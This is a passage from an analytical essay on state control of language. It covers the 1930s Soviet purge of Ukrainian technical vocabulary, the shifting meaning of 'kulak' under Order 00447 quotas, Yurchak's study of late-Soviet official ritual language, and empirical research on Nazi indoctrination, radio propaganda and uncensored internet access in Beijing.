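Vocabulary came next. Teams of reviewers went through the dictionaries of the 1920s, and in 1934 and 1935 the Academy published five bulletins of corrected terms, on medicine, mathematics, botany, physics and manufacturing, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Lexicography*. The one on mathematics was called *Against Nationalism in Mathematical Terminology*. The bulletins listed words to discard and words to use instead. Often the only reason they gave was the Russian equivalent, but some entries had a short comment. Hojsak reproduces many of them, including these:

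| Meaning | Discarded term | Replacement | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | *mirylo* | *masshtab* | "artificial divergence" between Russian and Ukrainian; "nationalist tendency" |
| Horizontal | *pozemnyi* | *horyzontalnyi* | "Polonism" |
| Inch | *tsal* | *diuim* | "Polonism" |
| Regularity | *pravylnist* | *zakonomirnist* | "invention" |
| A single swing | *pokhyt* | *kolyvannia* ("oscillation") | "artificial divergence" between Russian and Ukrainian; "nationalist tendency" |

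The 1935 bulletin on industrial terms reported that reviewers had changed 40 to 50 percent of the vocabulary in works from the early 1930s, when compilers were already becoming cautious. The campaign also reached literature. *Campaigning against the «nationalistic wrecking» in translations in Ukraine in 1933-35* describes attempts to regulate translated books, including translators' methods.

The reviewers were at their most reasonable with the words for telegraph and telephone. Some earlier terminologists had translated both halves of each word into Ukrainian, producing *znakohon* (roughly "sign-driver") for "telegraph" and *zvukohon* ("sound-driver") for "telephone". The reviewers replaced these with *telehraf* and *telefon*, arguing that Ukrainians already had both words. Speakers seem to have lost nothing, since the new words referred to the same devices and people would have drawn the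 same conclusions from them. The decision also kept the Ukrainian words close to the German and Polish ones as well as the Russian.

Khvylia claimed to be defending such international words, but the reviewers didn't apply that principle consistently. They replaced *zero* with *nul*, the Russian word, although French, English and Polish all use some form of "zero". Hojsak finds that Ukrainian could borrow a term only from the language that had supplied the Russian one. The mathematics bulletin is inconsistent in the same way, first complaining that Ukrainian terms had broken away from those of all civilized languages and later naming Russian as the language that mattered.

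### The case for the new words

The reformers were following a directive, but they also drew on the theory of Nikolai Marr, a Georgian-born linguist in Leningrad. Marr taught that language depends on class, a doctrine Stalin rejected in 1950. On this view, Ukrainian workers spoke more like Russian workers than like Ukrainian peasants, so a dictionary based on village speech served the wrong class, and presenting it as the language of the whole nation was a bourgeois trick.

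Even without Marr, the complaint had some merit. Many workers in the Donbas, the main industrial region, spoke Russian or a Ukrainian full of Russian words. The dictionary institute had instructed collectors to look for people who had little contact with other languages. The reformers objected that this meant consulting old villagers while discarding terms that technicians used every day. They also thought there were too many synonyms, a complaint partly supported by the mathematical vocabulary. Hojsak's list gives the old word *znachnyk* for both the abscissa and the ordinate, the two numbers that fix a point on a graph, so replacing it with two loan words removed an ambiguity.

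Workers knew the Russian terms partly because the empire had suppressed the Ukrainian ones. In 1927 only about 30 percent of technical literature in the republic was in Ukrainian, so fitters usually read manuals in Russian. The Russian terms were still familiar, but this history weakens the claim that the reformers were merely recording how the working class naturally spoke. If workers preferred *masshtab* to *mirylo*, they could have kept saying it, and a later edition of the 1920s dictionaries could have adopted it.

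Reports from schools cast further doubt on the claim that the new terms were easier. Inspectors complained that teachers were giving children of 12 to 15 too many Latin names, which the pupils garbled and could not remember. When answering aloud, the pupils became badly confused and lost confidence in what they knew. These reports cover only some schools, but the people who wrote them worked for the education system and had little to gain from exaggerating the trouble. A 1935 dictionary of mathematical terms helped pupils by printing some of the discarded words next to the new ones. Beside *diametr* it gave *poperechnyk*, which a child could connect with the ordinary word for "across".

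By this time nobody could safely make such points against the reform itself. Petrova (2025), in *Ukrainian Terminographic Criticism of the 1930s*, finds that few reviews of technical dictionaries appeared in that decade and that most were "devastating" attacks. The people best able to reply were in prison, in exile or afraid. Hryhorii Holoskevych, whose spelling dictionary had helped to spread the 1929 rules, was arrested in August 1929 and later killed himself in exile, according to the Holodomor Museum's *"Kharkiv spelling" as one of the successes of Ukrainization* (2022). Oleksandr Yanata, a botanist who had collected Ukrainian plant names since his student days, died in the Kolyma camps in 1938. Olena Kurylo, who compiled the chemical dictionary of 1923, moved to Moscow to escape arrest, but the police found her there in 1938 and she was sent to Karaganda in Kazakhstan. There is no trace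 of her after her release in 1946.

### Did the new words change concepts?

Most of the replacements probably didn't change any concept. An engineer who switched from *mirylo* to *masshtab* still read a map's scale the same way.

The clearest exceptions are terms that had no counterpart in Russian. *Pokhyt* meant one swing, such as a pendulum's, and *kolyvannia* meant swinging in general. The physics bulletin kept only *kolyvannia*. The reviewers similarly dropped many short nouns for the result of a process, such as *obrib*, and used *obrobka* for both the processing and its result. English speakers manage with similar words, such as "building", which can mean an activity or a house. A Ukrainian physicist could still say "one swing" in two words. The distinction took slightly longer to express and became easier to overlook, roughly as one would expect from the experiments on number and color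 words.

The campaign did more to change what people inferred about someone who used a word. Before 1933 *mirylo* was a technical term for scales. Afterwards an editor who let it through was printing a word that an official list had linked with nationalism. This is a kind of revaluation, but people came to disapprove of the word and its user, not of scales. The letter ґ became suspect in the same way.

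Horbyk and Palko argue that the reforms also changed the idea of the Ukrainian language itself. In their view, a written standard helps people to see themselves as a group, and the reformers removed what distinguished Ukrainian from Russian in order to present Ukrainians as a branch of a larger people rather than a separate one. The decree's phrase "artificial segregation" supports their account of the aim, but we can't tell from spelling codes whether a pupil who wrote *linhvistyka* with a г felt any less Ukrainian.

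### How a dictionary gains control

A girl who read *horyzontalnyi* in a 1935 textbook was in the same position as the pharmacy customer whose health ministry had changed the textbooks. She trusted her teacher, and her teacher trusted a school dictionary. Publishers issued ten new school dictionaries between 1933 and 1935. The girl never came across *pozemnyi*, the word that *horyzontalnyi* replaced, so nobody had to persuade her that it was a Polish intrusion.

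Readers trusted the Academy on Ukrainian terms because of the work of the old institute, which had built up three million index cards by 1929. The institute's successors took over the Academy's name and the card files, and spent much of their time removing unwanted words from the files. Readers who deferred to the Academy because it had studied how people spoke were now deferring to a party commission, often without knowing it.

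Most of the institute's dictionaries had gone from Ukrainian to Russian, and critics in 1933 objected that this made Russian look like the derived language. The new school dictionaries went from Russian to Ukrainian. A reader looked up a Russian word and found its approved Ukrainian match, so a Ukrainian word without a Russian counterpart, such as *pokhyt*, had no obvious place.

People are most likely to defer to authorities on words they rarely use outside school or work. A grandmother could go on calling a button a *gudzyk*, with a hard "g", even when the alphabet had no letter for that sound, but few families had their own word for a technical term such as "ordinate". The reformers concentrated on foreign words, names and technical terms, where ordinary speakers were least able to resist. This probably helps to explain why their changes lasted so much longer than most of the Nazi vocabulary,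 though the Soviet government also had more than fifty years to enforce them.

### The return of the old books

Censors withdrew the condemned dictionaries and put them in closed library stores, but did not destroy every copy. Ukrainians in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania rejected the 1933 rules and kept the earlier ones. Many periodicals in German-occupied Ukraine also returned to the earlier rules between 1941 and 1944.

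The letter ґ took longer to return in Soviet publications. In 1943 linguists drafting another spelling code tried to restore it in a few native words. Pavlo Tychyna, a poet then in charge of education, refused to sign the rules without it. According to Karunyk, he relented in May 1945 after learning of Stalin's "direct instruction" against the letter. Linguists asked for it again in the 1960s, this time in print, but without success. It came back only in the rules of 1990, for native words and one loan word, "zigzag". A new code in 2019 restored more of the old spelling.

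After independence in 1991, publishers reprinted many of the institute's dictionaries, which became a foundation for modern technical Ukrainian. Readers could choose terms from them, roughly as the compilers had intended when they called the dictionaries projects. Ukrainians did not take back every term, and they still say *telefon*. Hojsak attributes much of the difference between today's Ukrainian and Polish mathematical terms to the purge of the 1930s.

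### The marks in the two reforms

The state controlled the schools and most of the presses in Soviet Ukraine during both reforms. This control made the second reform effective, but it was hardly weaker in 1929, when the new rules also became compulsory. A near-monopoly therefore looks more like a means of abuse than what makes a change illegitimate.

The two cases differ much more clearly in how far alternatives were suppressed. In 1927 the losing side could publish its arguments, and the dictionaries printed rival terms side by side. In 1933 the authorities made the rival books unavailable and arrested many of the people who had written them. They mainly punished compilers, editors and teachers, and there is no sign that anyone went to prison merely for saying *mirylo* at work. Accountability had been weak under Skrypnyk, because voters couldn't dismiss him, but critics could at least influence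 the draft, whereas Khvylia's commission didn't ask for criticism.

The changes were only partly concealed. The bulletins announced their political purpose in their titles, and the decree stated openly that Ukrainian should move closer to Russian. But the commission dropped 19 of the 55 rules on loan words and proper names without mentioning them, and pupils who never saw the old dictionaries could not know what had been removed.

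The word lists contain almost no self-serving changes. Replacing *pokhyt*, for example, protected no official from blame. The rewriting is still a clear case of abuse, so abuse doesn't have to be self-serving, even if self-interest explains a great deal about "special treatment" or "propaganda".

The new scientific terms also kept their meaning, because an angle of 90 degrees was the same under any name. But "nationalist" lost meaning as officials applied it to a letter, to the gender of nouns and to the Polish-sounding word for an inch, and being called a nationalist could lead to a person's death. In 1937 the party accused Khvylia of bourgeois nationalism, and the newspapers began to attack the spelling he had introduced to eliminate it.

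## Soviet political words under Stalin and after him

Soviet officials had emptied the word "kulak" of meaning in much the same way as "nationalist", and the history of "kulak" is easier to follow. The government wrote a test for who was a kulak, abandoned it, and kept using the word to decide whom to deport and later whom to shoot. After Stalin died in 1953, the party stopped killing people on that scale, but its official language became more rigid. According to one influential account, Soviet citizens of the 1970s reproduced that language exactly while paying little attention to its literal meaning.

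### From moneylender to kulak's helper

*Kulak* is Russian for "fist". Before the revolution, peasants used it for a moneylender or dealer who had his neighbors in his grip. The Bolsheviks made it an economic term for the top layer of the peasantry, those who lived partly off other people's labor. This layer was hard to define, because most villagers owned little, and a family might hire a laborer one year and work for somebody else the next. Moshe Lewin's *Bönderna och sovjetmakten* (1966), the Swedish edition of his study of peasants and Soviet power, puts the peasantry at about 25 million households and devotes two chapters to the problem of dividing them into classes.

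The question of who counted as a kulak became urgent after a grain crisis in the winter of 1927–28, when Stalin turned to collective farming. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine gives the definition that the government issued on 21 May 1929. A kulak farm had a yearly income of at least 300 rubles per person and 1,500 per family. It also had to meet one of these conditions: it hired labor, owned a motorized machine such as a mill or churn, rented out equipment or buildings, engaged in trade, or had income that did not come from work, which covered priests.

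People who met these criteria were not rich, since an average industrial worker had about the same income. But a family could add up its earnings and show an official that it earned too little to qualify. It could also leave the category, and many peasants sold animals or dismissed a hired hand to do so.

Few families earned even 300 rubles per person, and the government soon let local authorities set their own criteria, but it still set numbers for how many peasants should count as kulaks. In April 1930 The Harvard Crimson's *A New Czar* reported instructions that kulaks must not exceed three percent of the population, or about four million people. It also reported that officials had driven even poor peasants from their homes as kulaks. According to UCRDC's *Harvest of Despair*, an account by a Ukrainian Canadian documentation center, the authorities gave each region a percentage of peasants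 to expropriate because kulaks were so hard to define. Local activists often exceeded that percentage to prove their zeal.

Activists also used the word *podkulachnik*, or kulak's helper, for people who fit no definition of a kulak. A *podkulachnik* could be as poor as anyone in the village, but he might have spoken against the collective farm or defended a neighbor whom officials wanted to deport. The label extended the penalties for being a kulak to people with none of a kulak's property. It also made it dangerous to dispute that someone was a kulak, because a peasant who pointed out that his neighbor had one cow and had never hired anybody could be labeled a kulak's helper himself. In 1930 and 1931 the authorities deported about 1.8 million people under these labels.

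### Class as an official label

In *Who Was the Soviet Kulak?* (1966), Lewin came close to concluding that a kulak was whoever the authorities declared to be one. Sheila Fitzpatrick's *Ascribing Class* (1993) explains why the authorities had to make such declarations. The Bolsheviks had taken power in the name of the working class, but revolution and civil war had broken up the classes that their theory described. Many workers had gone back to their villages, and many landowners had fled. The state nevertheless handed out votes, rations and university places partly by class, so officials had to assign each person a class.

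Fitzpatrick compares the classes that Soviet officials assigned to people with the legal estates of tsarist Russia, such as the nobility and the clergy, which fixed a subject's rights and duties. In Marx's sense, people's class depends on how they make their living and changes when that changes. An assigned class was much harder to lose, and officials often assigned it to a person's children too. A kulak's daughter might work in a factory and hide her family background. If a colleague found out, people would say he had unmasked an enemy, although she did the same job as everybody else.

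By the mid-1930s collectivization had left few private farms, and hardly anyone could be a kulak in the 1929 sense of the word. Officials now spoke of "former kulaks", a label that applied no matter how a person currently lived. The constitution of December 1936 gave these people the vote, but eight months later the police began rounding them up to be shot.

### Order 00447

On 2 July 1937 the Politburo, the party's top committee, blamed sabotage and other crimes mainly on kulaks and criminals who had returned home after serving their sentences. According to a history published by the Hoover Institution, the Politburo told regional party and police chiefs to register all these people. Within five days the chiefs had to report how many they would shoot and how many they would imprison.

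Nikolai Yezhov, head of the NKVD, the political police, followed this with secret Order 00447 on 30 July. The order covered many groups besides former kulaks, including members of banned parties, veterans of the anti-Bolshevik armies, tsarist officials, clergy and horse thieves (Orton, 2023, *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)*). Yezhov divided them all into two categories. The police were to shoot the "most active" and send the "less active but nonetheless hostile" to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. A panel of three officials, called a troika, decided each case after an investigation that was to be "swift and simplified".

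The order set figures for every region. These examples come from another translation, Ezhov (1937), in *Mass Repressions*, which spells Yezhov's name differently.

| Region | To be shot | To be imprisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 500 | 1,000 |
| Azerbaijan | 1,500 | 3,750 |
| Belorussia | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Leningrad region | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Moscow region | 5,000 | 30,000 |

The planned total was between 250,000 and 270,000 people, depending on the version of the text. Yezhov claimed to have based the figures on local registers, but they are too round to be honest counts. Armenia's figures, for example, were exactly 500 people to be shot and exactly 1,000 to be sent to camps.

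When officials apply a test for who is a kulak, they examine people one at a time, and the total is the number who meet it. A quota sets the total before they examine anyone. Suppose a district chief has to produce 100 former kulaks and has 60 on his register. He can report a shortfall, or he can look for 40 more people who once owned a second horse, or whose uncle did. If he has 140 on the register, he can leave 40 of them alone for now, though their pasts are no different from those of the people he arrests. Two people with identical histories can therefore be treated differently, and a man cannot escape arrest by proving facts about himself, because the outcome depends on how many others the chief has found.

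Officially, regional chiefs could go below these figures but needed Yezhov's permission to exceed them. They could also move people between the two categories, and the order does not mention needing new evidence to move someone from the camp list to the execution list. In practice, the chiefs kept asking for higher limits. An official who found few enemies in 1937 could easily come under suspicion himself. According to The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*, executions eventually reached about five times the original figure, and prison and camp sentences about double. In sixteen months the troikas sentenced 767,000 people under this order, including 387,000 to death.

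Yezhov even let troikas send a condemned person's relatives to a camp before they had done anything, if they were "capable of active anti-Soviet actions". That description fits almost any adult with a grievance. The Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region (4 Feb ’38*, No 95/III)* (2016) notes that because the quotas were arbitrary and the decisions so rapid, we cannot be certain that the people convicted as kulaks had been kulaks, or that those convicted as members of old parties had ever belonged to them.

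In Thomasson's terms, officials stretched "kulak" until it had almost no entry rules left, while its exit rules became deadly.

"Enemy of the people" started with even less of a test for deciding who qualified. Lenin's government used the phrase within weeks of taking power, when it ordered the arrest of leaders of the liberal Kadet party. The 1936 constitution came close to defining the phrase by calling people who commit offenses against public property enemies of the people. During the terror, officials applied it to generals, engineers, old Bolsheviks and anyone else they arrested for disloyalty. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor as party leader, denounced him in a secret speech to a party congress and complained that the term had made it unnecessary to prove that an opponent was wrong. He also falsely claimed that Stalin had invented it, which was convenient for a party that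 had used the term under Lenin.

### Stalin as the final interpreter

Local officials decided who counted as a kulak, but Stalin could decide what party doctrine meant on any subject. In 1950 he did so for linguistics, where Marr's theory that language depends on class had long been the official Marxist position.

That May the party newspaper *Pravda* opened a discussion with an article by the Georgian linguist Arnold Chikobava, a critic of Marr. It printed arguments on both sides for several weeks, and on 20 June it published an article by Stalin, who wrote that he was no linguist but did know something about Marxism. He denied that each class had its own language or that a new economic system produced a new one. He argued that Russian had served landowners and peasants alike before the revolution and had changed little since. He also accused Marr's followers of silencing their critics,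 and wrote that no science could develop without a conflict of opinions.

That ended the conflict of opinions. Marr's leading disciple, Ivan Meshchaninov, recanted in *Pravda* within weeks and lost his post as head of a linguistics institute.

Linguists today would agree with Stalin that Marr was wrong, and Soviet research improved once scholars could ignore Marr. Stalin also gave reasons, some of them good. But in early June a scholar could have defended Marr as the Marxist authority on language, and by the end of the month the same defense was an error against Marxism, although Marx's writings had not changed. The test of whether a view was "Marxist" was, in effect, whether Stalin agreed with it, and linguists could apply that test only after he had spoken. Nobody could have organized a petition against his ruling, as scientists could against the new definition of "planet".

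### Official language without an editor

In *Everything was forever, until it was no more*, a study of the last generation to grow up in the Soviet Union, the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak treats Stalin's death as a turning point for official language. While Stalin lived, he stood outside that language and could pronounce a phrase correct or incorrect. Nobody had that authority after he died, so the safest wording for an official drafting a speech was whatever had already appeared in print.

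Officials therefore copied existing texts. Sheila Fitzpatrick, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books, describes how they moved whole blocks of text from one document to another, built their arguments to a fixed pattern and always paired certain nouns with the same adjectives. Masha, who in the mid-1980s was on her school's committee of the Komsomol, the party's youth league, had admired such "serious and unclear phraseology" since childhood. She learned to produce it so well that she often couldn't explain in her own words what she had written.

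Yurchak's main example is a vote at a meeting. He uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between stating something and doing something by speaking. A vote both states the voter's opinion and counts as a vote, with consequences under the organization's rules. Yurchak claims that after Stalin the second function came to matter far more than the first.

At a Komsomol meeting in an engineering institute in 1978, the secretary might read out a resolution on studying the decisions of the latest party congress, most of it copied from the previous year's, while some members read novels under the table. When he asks who is in favor, they all raise their hands, and he writes "unanimously" in the minutes. His question is literally about whether they agree with the resolution, but on Yurchak's account he is really asking whether they are the sort of people who understand that the ritual has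 to take place. Secretaries often asked members to attend and vote as a favor between friends, so that everyone could avoid trouble.

The show of hands still has practical effects. The branch has met its obligations, the secretary stays out of trouble, and he may now be able to book the hall for a concert. In remarks published by Postsocialism, Yurchak denies that such votes were meaningless or that everyone was pretending. Voting let people take part in a life that made sense to them, and the state did not fully control what that life meant.

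This differs from Orwell's doublethink, which requires a Party member to believe the official statement as well as repeat it. A Soviet voter could ignore the statement and still care about socialism. Andrei, a Komsomol secretary in Leningrad, believed in socialism and later called losing that belief his "personal tragedy". He also organized rock concerts, although the authorities often condemned rock as a degenerate Western import.

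Jokes depended on the same fixed forms. ARTMargins' *Interview with Alexei Yurchak* describes his view that repetitive official language and inventive everyday language needed each other. The rock group AVIA, which Yurchak once managed, had up to twenty performers in workers' overalls march in columns on stage and shout slogans with frightening cheerfulness. Some spectators thought the group supported the Soviet system and others thought it opposed the system, but Yurchak thought both were wrong.

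### The people who wrote the texts

The officials who wrote party resolutions could care a great deal about what the resolutions meant. *The ‘Creative Bureaucrat’* (Humphrey 2008) uses the memoirs of Georgii Smirnov, who worked for decades in the party's propaganda apparatus, and several of his colleagues. In 1972 one of these colleagues, Anatoly Chernyaev, drafted a passage for a speech by the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev. It widened "the working class" to include more than manual laborers, which could have affected many areas of policy. A hostile colleague found the same definition in the work of a French "revisionist", a Marxist who had strayed from the official line. The department split, Chernyaev faced expulsion from the party, and frightened colleagues avoided looking him in the face.

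People risked their careers over the definition of "working class", which they would not have done if the phrase had no content. Chernyaev's supporters argued that the concept had to be tested against the facts of Soviet life. But his enemies' strongest argument was that the wrong person had already used the same definition. This is closer to Yurchak's picture of a language in which the correct source matters more than the facts.

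Other stories show that officials did not simply copy. Smirnov's superior Konstantinov lost his temper at the use of "struggle" for everything the party did, and shouted for another word. Soon after his promotion to the Central Committee staff, Smirnov quoted a *Pravda* editorial in a draft. His superiors laughed and crossed it out, because in their office *Pravda* was something to argue with. Lower down, lecturers had to improvise. When the government sharply raised food prices in 1962, officials had to explain this to audiences who had heard that a planned economy would keep prices stable or lower them. Humphrey concludes that anonymous copying was mainly a habit of the middle ranks.

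Ambitious officials wrote these memoirs after the system had failed, and they had reason to remember themselves as independent thinkers. Humphrey acknowledges that Smirnov, like anyone else, would describe his life's work favorably. Still, Yurchak and Humphrey largely study different people, and a drafter could spend weeks arguing over a phrase that meant nothing to the student who later voted for it.

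Yurchak and Humphrey disagree more directly about how the system ended. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms of the late 1980s brought back open public discussion of the official language. Yurchak argues that this exposed a gap between words and experience that everybody already lived with. Humphrey replies that the reforms came from ideas that party officials had fought over for decades, and that *perestroika*, "reconstruction", was itself an official slogan like many before it. Her account better explains why the reforms began when they did, though Yurchak's is more helpful on why so many people abandoned the official language so quickly once they could.

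### Were words firmer under Stalin?

Yurchak's account also depends on a contrast with the years before 1953, which several critics doubt. Humphrey holds that stiff official language and many conflicting meanings existed together from the first years of Soviet rule. Petrov (2021), in *The rule of reality and the reality of the rule*, accuses Yurchak of misreading Claude Lefort, the French philosopher from whom he takes the idea of a "master" who holds an ideology together. Petrov argues that the contradiction lay inside Soviet ideology and that the change after Stalin began there, not with the loss of a man who had anchored the ideology from outside.

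The history of "kulak" supports the critics on one point, which is that officials in the 1930s were already using words with little regard for their literal meaning, even where the consequences were most serious. A troika in 1937 relied less on the economic meaning of "kulak" than Chernyaev's department did on that of "working class" in 1972. Yurchak could answer that he never claimed words were accurate under Stalin, only that somebody had the authority to correct them. That is a fair defense, and the linguistics affair is a good example of such authority. But it makes the change after 1953 narrower than it first appears. People lost a final judge of doctrine, though official words had not reliably matched the facts before then either.

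### Did empty words leave people free?

The novelist Aleksandr Zinoviev thought that nobody could escape the official ideology, whatever they said to their friends. He compared people to particles in a magnetic field, which cannot avoid taking on a charge. Yurchak thinks that many did escape. One of his informants, Inna, who was born in 1958, recalled that she and her friends never discussed politics and did not watch television or read newspapers until about 1986. Yurchak calls this being *vnye*, or "outside", which meant living within the system without being for or against it.

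Platt and Nathans (2011), in *Socialist in Form, Indeterminate in Content*, think Yurchak trusts such memories too much. Inna gave her interview after the Soviet collapse, when everybody's view of the past had changed. They also found that Yurchak had altered the tone of an earlier piece of evidence. In 1985 a woman told the anthropologist Nancy Ries "smugly" that Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, did not exist for people like her. In Yurchak's version she said it "with sincerity and passion". Platt and Nathans suspect that she was trying not to think about Sakharov. Another of Yurchak's informants, Olesya, found it repulsive to listen to a dissenting fellow student because he expected an answer she did not want to give, and people rarely react so strongly to something irrelevant to them.

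These examples show pressure, but also that people could tell what they were avoiding. Olesya said she was able to analyze things as the student did and chose not to. In Natalia Baranskaia's story "A Week Like Any Other" (1969), which Platt and Nathans discuss, an overworked mother has to speak unprepared at a political seminar. She strings together phrases about "antagonistic" and "nonantagonistic" contradictions, from which the audience learns nothing. In her diary of the same week, she describes the strain of her job and family frankly, so using empty phrases in public has not damaged the language she uses for her own life.

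Plenty of evidence outside fiction shows that people kept their own judgment. *Socialist Worlds of Dissent and Discontent after Stalinism*, a review of four studies, describes critical remarks from across the Soviet bloc in the three decades after Stalin's death, including an obscenity shouted at a statue of Stalin in Tallinn. Many of these remarks came to light only when archives opened after 1989. They cannot show how common such views were, because people who kept quiet left no record.

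Official words may have restricted the people who took them seriously more than those who repeated them without thinking. Near the end of the war, Smirnov dreamed that he was complaining to Stalin that Soviet elections offered no choice of candidates. Stalin replied that there was a war on, and Smirnov woke up deeply impressed. Humphrey observes that decades later Smirnov could still look for change only within Marxist theory. Official words could also be useful. Alexandr, a young rock enthusiast in Novosibirsk, heard that a professor of aesthetics considered rock trivial. He answered in faultless official style, calling her a "dogmatist" who "lagged behind" his generation. He knew what he meant by both expressions, so the vocabulary was not equally meaningless to everyone.

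The vote at the institute suggests that the emptied vocabulary affected people's thoughts less than their knowledge of each other's thoughts. A member who thinks the resolution absurd looks around and sees forty raised hands, one of them her own. She keeps her opinion but doesn't learn how many people share it, and neither do they. The sociologist Yuri Levada remembered the principle as "no one was supposed to know that somebody disagreed". People need to know that others disagree before they can form an opposition. If the vocabulary did hide disagreement in this way, that would also help to explain a paradox with which Yurchak begins, that the Soviet collapse was unimaginable beforehand but unsurprising when it came.

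### What changed between the marks of 1937 and those of the 1970s

The party controlled the presses and schools both under Stalin and after him, though foreign radio later weakened its monopoly on information. When the popular war hero Marshal Zhukov lost his post, Smirnov was about to lecture in Turkmenistan. His superiors telephoned him urgently because somebody in the audience might already have heard the news from abroad. The party also kept suppressing alternatives to its own political categories. Khrushchev's attack on Stalin opened a real debate about ideology, but under Brezhnev independent public criticism of those categories almost disappeared.

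Punishment changed far more after Stalin. The third mark concerns speakers who keep an old usage, but most victims of Order 00447 suffered because an official had applied a word to them, regardless of their own usage. The word "podkulachnik" had linked the two dangers, because a neighbor who insisted on the older, narrower meaning of "kulak" could also become a target. By the 1970s, an official might lose his career over a definition, and ordinary people who refused to take part in the ritual could expect their colleagues to be irritated. One of Yurchak's informants disliked a man at his publishing house who would not pay his Komsomol dues, because the refusal could cause problems for others.

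Concealment was important in 1937. The government had announced its criteria for kulaks in 1929, but Order 00447 was top secret, so people did not know that their region had a quota to fill. Voting in the 1970s involved no comparable secret, because everyone in the room understood the routine. Accountability was missing in both periods. A person sentenced by a troika could not appeal to a court, and after Stalin it was often hard to find out who had written a phrase, let alone remove that person.

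The use of "kulak" was also self-serving. Yezhov's order blames former kulaks and other "anti-Soviet elements" for sabotage on collective farms and in industry, so failures there did not have to count against the policy. The standard resolution protected the leaders less directly, by making every decision look unanimous.

Political words were emptied of meaning both under Stalin and after him, but with very different results. By 1937 there was no longer a test for who counted as a "kulak", and officials used the word to send hundreds of thousands of people to their deaths or to camps. The resolution at the institute may have meant even less to those who voted for it, but it led only to a line in the minutes. So the harm from an emptied word depends heavily on who can apply it to other people and what happens to those people as a result.

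## Evidence on whether controlled language and media changed minds

Klemperer and Yurchak's informants described the people they knew, so their accounts cannot show how common a belief was in the whole population. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure whether state control of schools, radio and the internet changed people's opinions. They need to compare people under that control with similar people who escaped it, who are hard to find because dictatorships try to control everyone. Researchers have therefore relied on accidental differences in exposure, such as those caused by a person's year of birth or distance from a radio transmitter, and in one case ran an experiment.

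### Growing up under the Nazis

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used a national survey that asked Germans seven questions about Jews in 1996 and again in 2006. They studied about 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents in 264 towns. They counted respondents as committed antisemites if those respondents chose 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale for each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

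About 4 percent of respondents met that standard, but the figure was about 10 percent among those born in the 1930s and 3.6 percent among everyone else. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, the gap was 5.8 percentage points. Older Germans are more antisemitic in general, which might explain part of the gap, but it was still 3.9 points when the comparison included only people born before 1950.

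People born in the 1920s spent longer in Nazi schools and youth groups, and on average they too had a worse opinion of Jews than other Germans. Yet the men among them were no more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS, and died in the war. As evidence, they show that in towns with a record of antisemitic violence, fewer men of that age survived to enter the sample.

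It is also uncertain which part of a Nazi childhood had this effect. The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats or party members per head in a town did not predict how much more antisemitic its 1930s generation was. Voigtländer and Voth therefore attribute the effect to the schools and the Hitler Youth, whose official handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to race. They infer this by elimination, because schools and youth groups reached children everywhere and their influence can't be tested by comparing towns. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger, and comparing birth years can't easily separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of what the children were taught.

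The strongest evidence for indoctrination is geographical. The gap between the 1930s generation and others was largest in towns where antisemitic parties had done well in elections between 1890 and 1912, and there is no obvious reason why hunger would produce that pattern. Nazi teaching seems to have worked best on children whose parents and neighbors already agreed with it. It had some effect elsewhere too, since the estimated gap was still about 4 points in towns where those parties had won no votes.

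### Radio before and after January 1933

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Maja Adena and colleagues, 2015) compares places with good and poor radio reception. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government broadcast pro-government political news, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could receive these broadcasts. The broadcasts turned pro-Nazi after Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. By the March election the effect had reversed, and radio later helped the party recruit members.

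Once the Nazis were firmly in power, their broadcasts increased antisemitic acts and denunciations of Jews most in places where antisemitism had a long history. In places where it had historically been weak, the broadcasts made such acts less common.

Radio reception depends largely on transmitters and hills, so comparing places with better and worse reception gives better evidence than comparing people who chose to listen with people who didn't. The results from Adena's team are compatible with Voigtländer and Voth's finding that local radio ownership made no difference, because Voigtländer and Voth measured what people still believed fifty or more years after a Nazi childhood, while Adena's team measured what people did at the time. Someone might denounce a neighbor after a broadcast because it had convinced him, or because he had learned from it what the authorities would now reward.

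### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in 2015 and set aside the 331 who already used software to get around China's internet censorship. Two thirds of the others, chosen at random, received such software free for 18 months. Many of these students also got four months of encouragement to read foreign news. They received newsletters about blocked websites for two months, and then four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times.

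Free access alone did little to get students reading foreign news. Only 55 percent of the students who received nothing else activated the software, although 86 percent of those who won a free video subscription activated it within a week. Of the students who used the software regularly, fewer than 5 percent often looked at foreign news. The newsletters hardly helped, but the quizzes raised average reading of the Times to 5.6 minutes a week among those with working software. Much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped, and about 23 percent of the encouraged students later renewed their subscription with their own money.

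Those few minutes were associated with large changes of opinion. The encouraged students' trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than that of students who had not been reading foreign news. They were 42 percent more likely to have heard of protests such as the one in Hong Kong in 2014, while almost nobody in any group claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had made up. They were no more likely to report joining protests, but the share planning graduate study abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher than the other students' 21.1 percent.

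Chen and Yang think the students showed little interest at first because they underestimated how much they would learn, though they can't rule out that the quizzes created a habit. Fear probably doesn't explain the initial lack of interest, since $2.50 would not tempt a frightened person. Ignorance of the censorship doesn't explain it either, because fewer than 1 percent of the students were unaware of it.

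The students also seem to have answered honestly. At the start, 68.9 percent of those asked directly said they did not completely trust the central government. Others said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. Their answers implied a figure of 69.7 percent.

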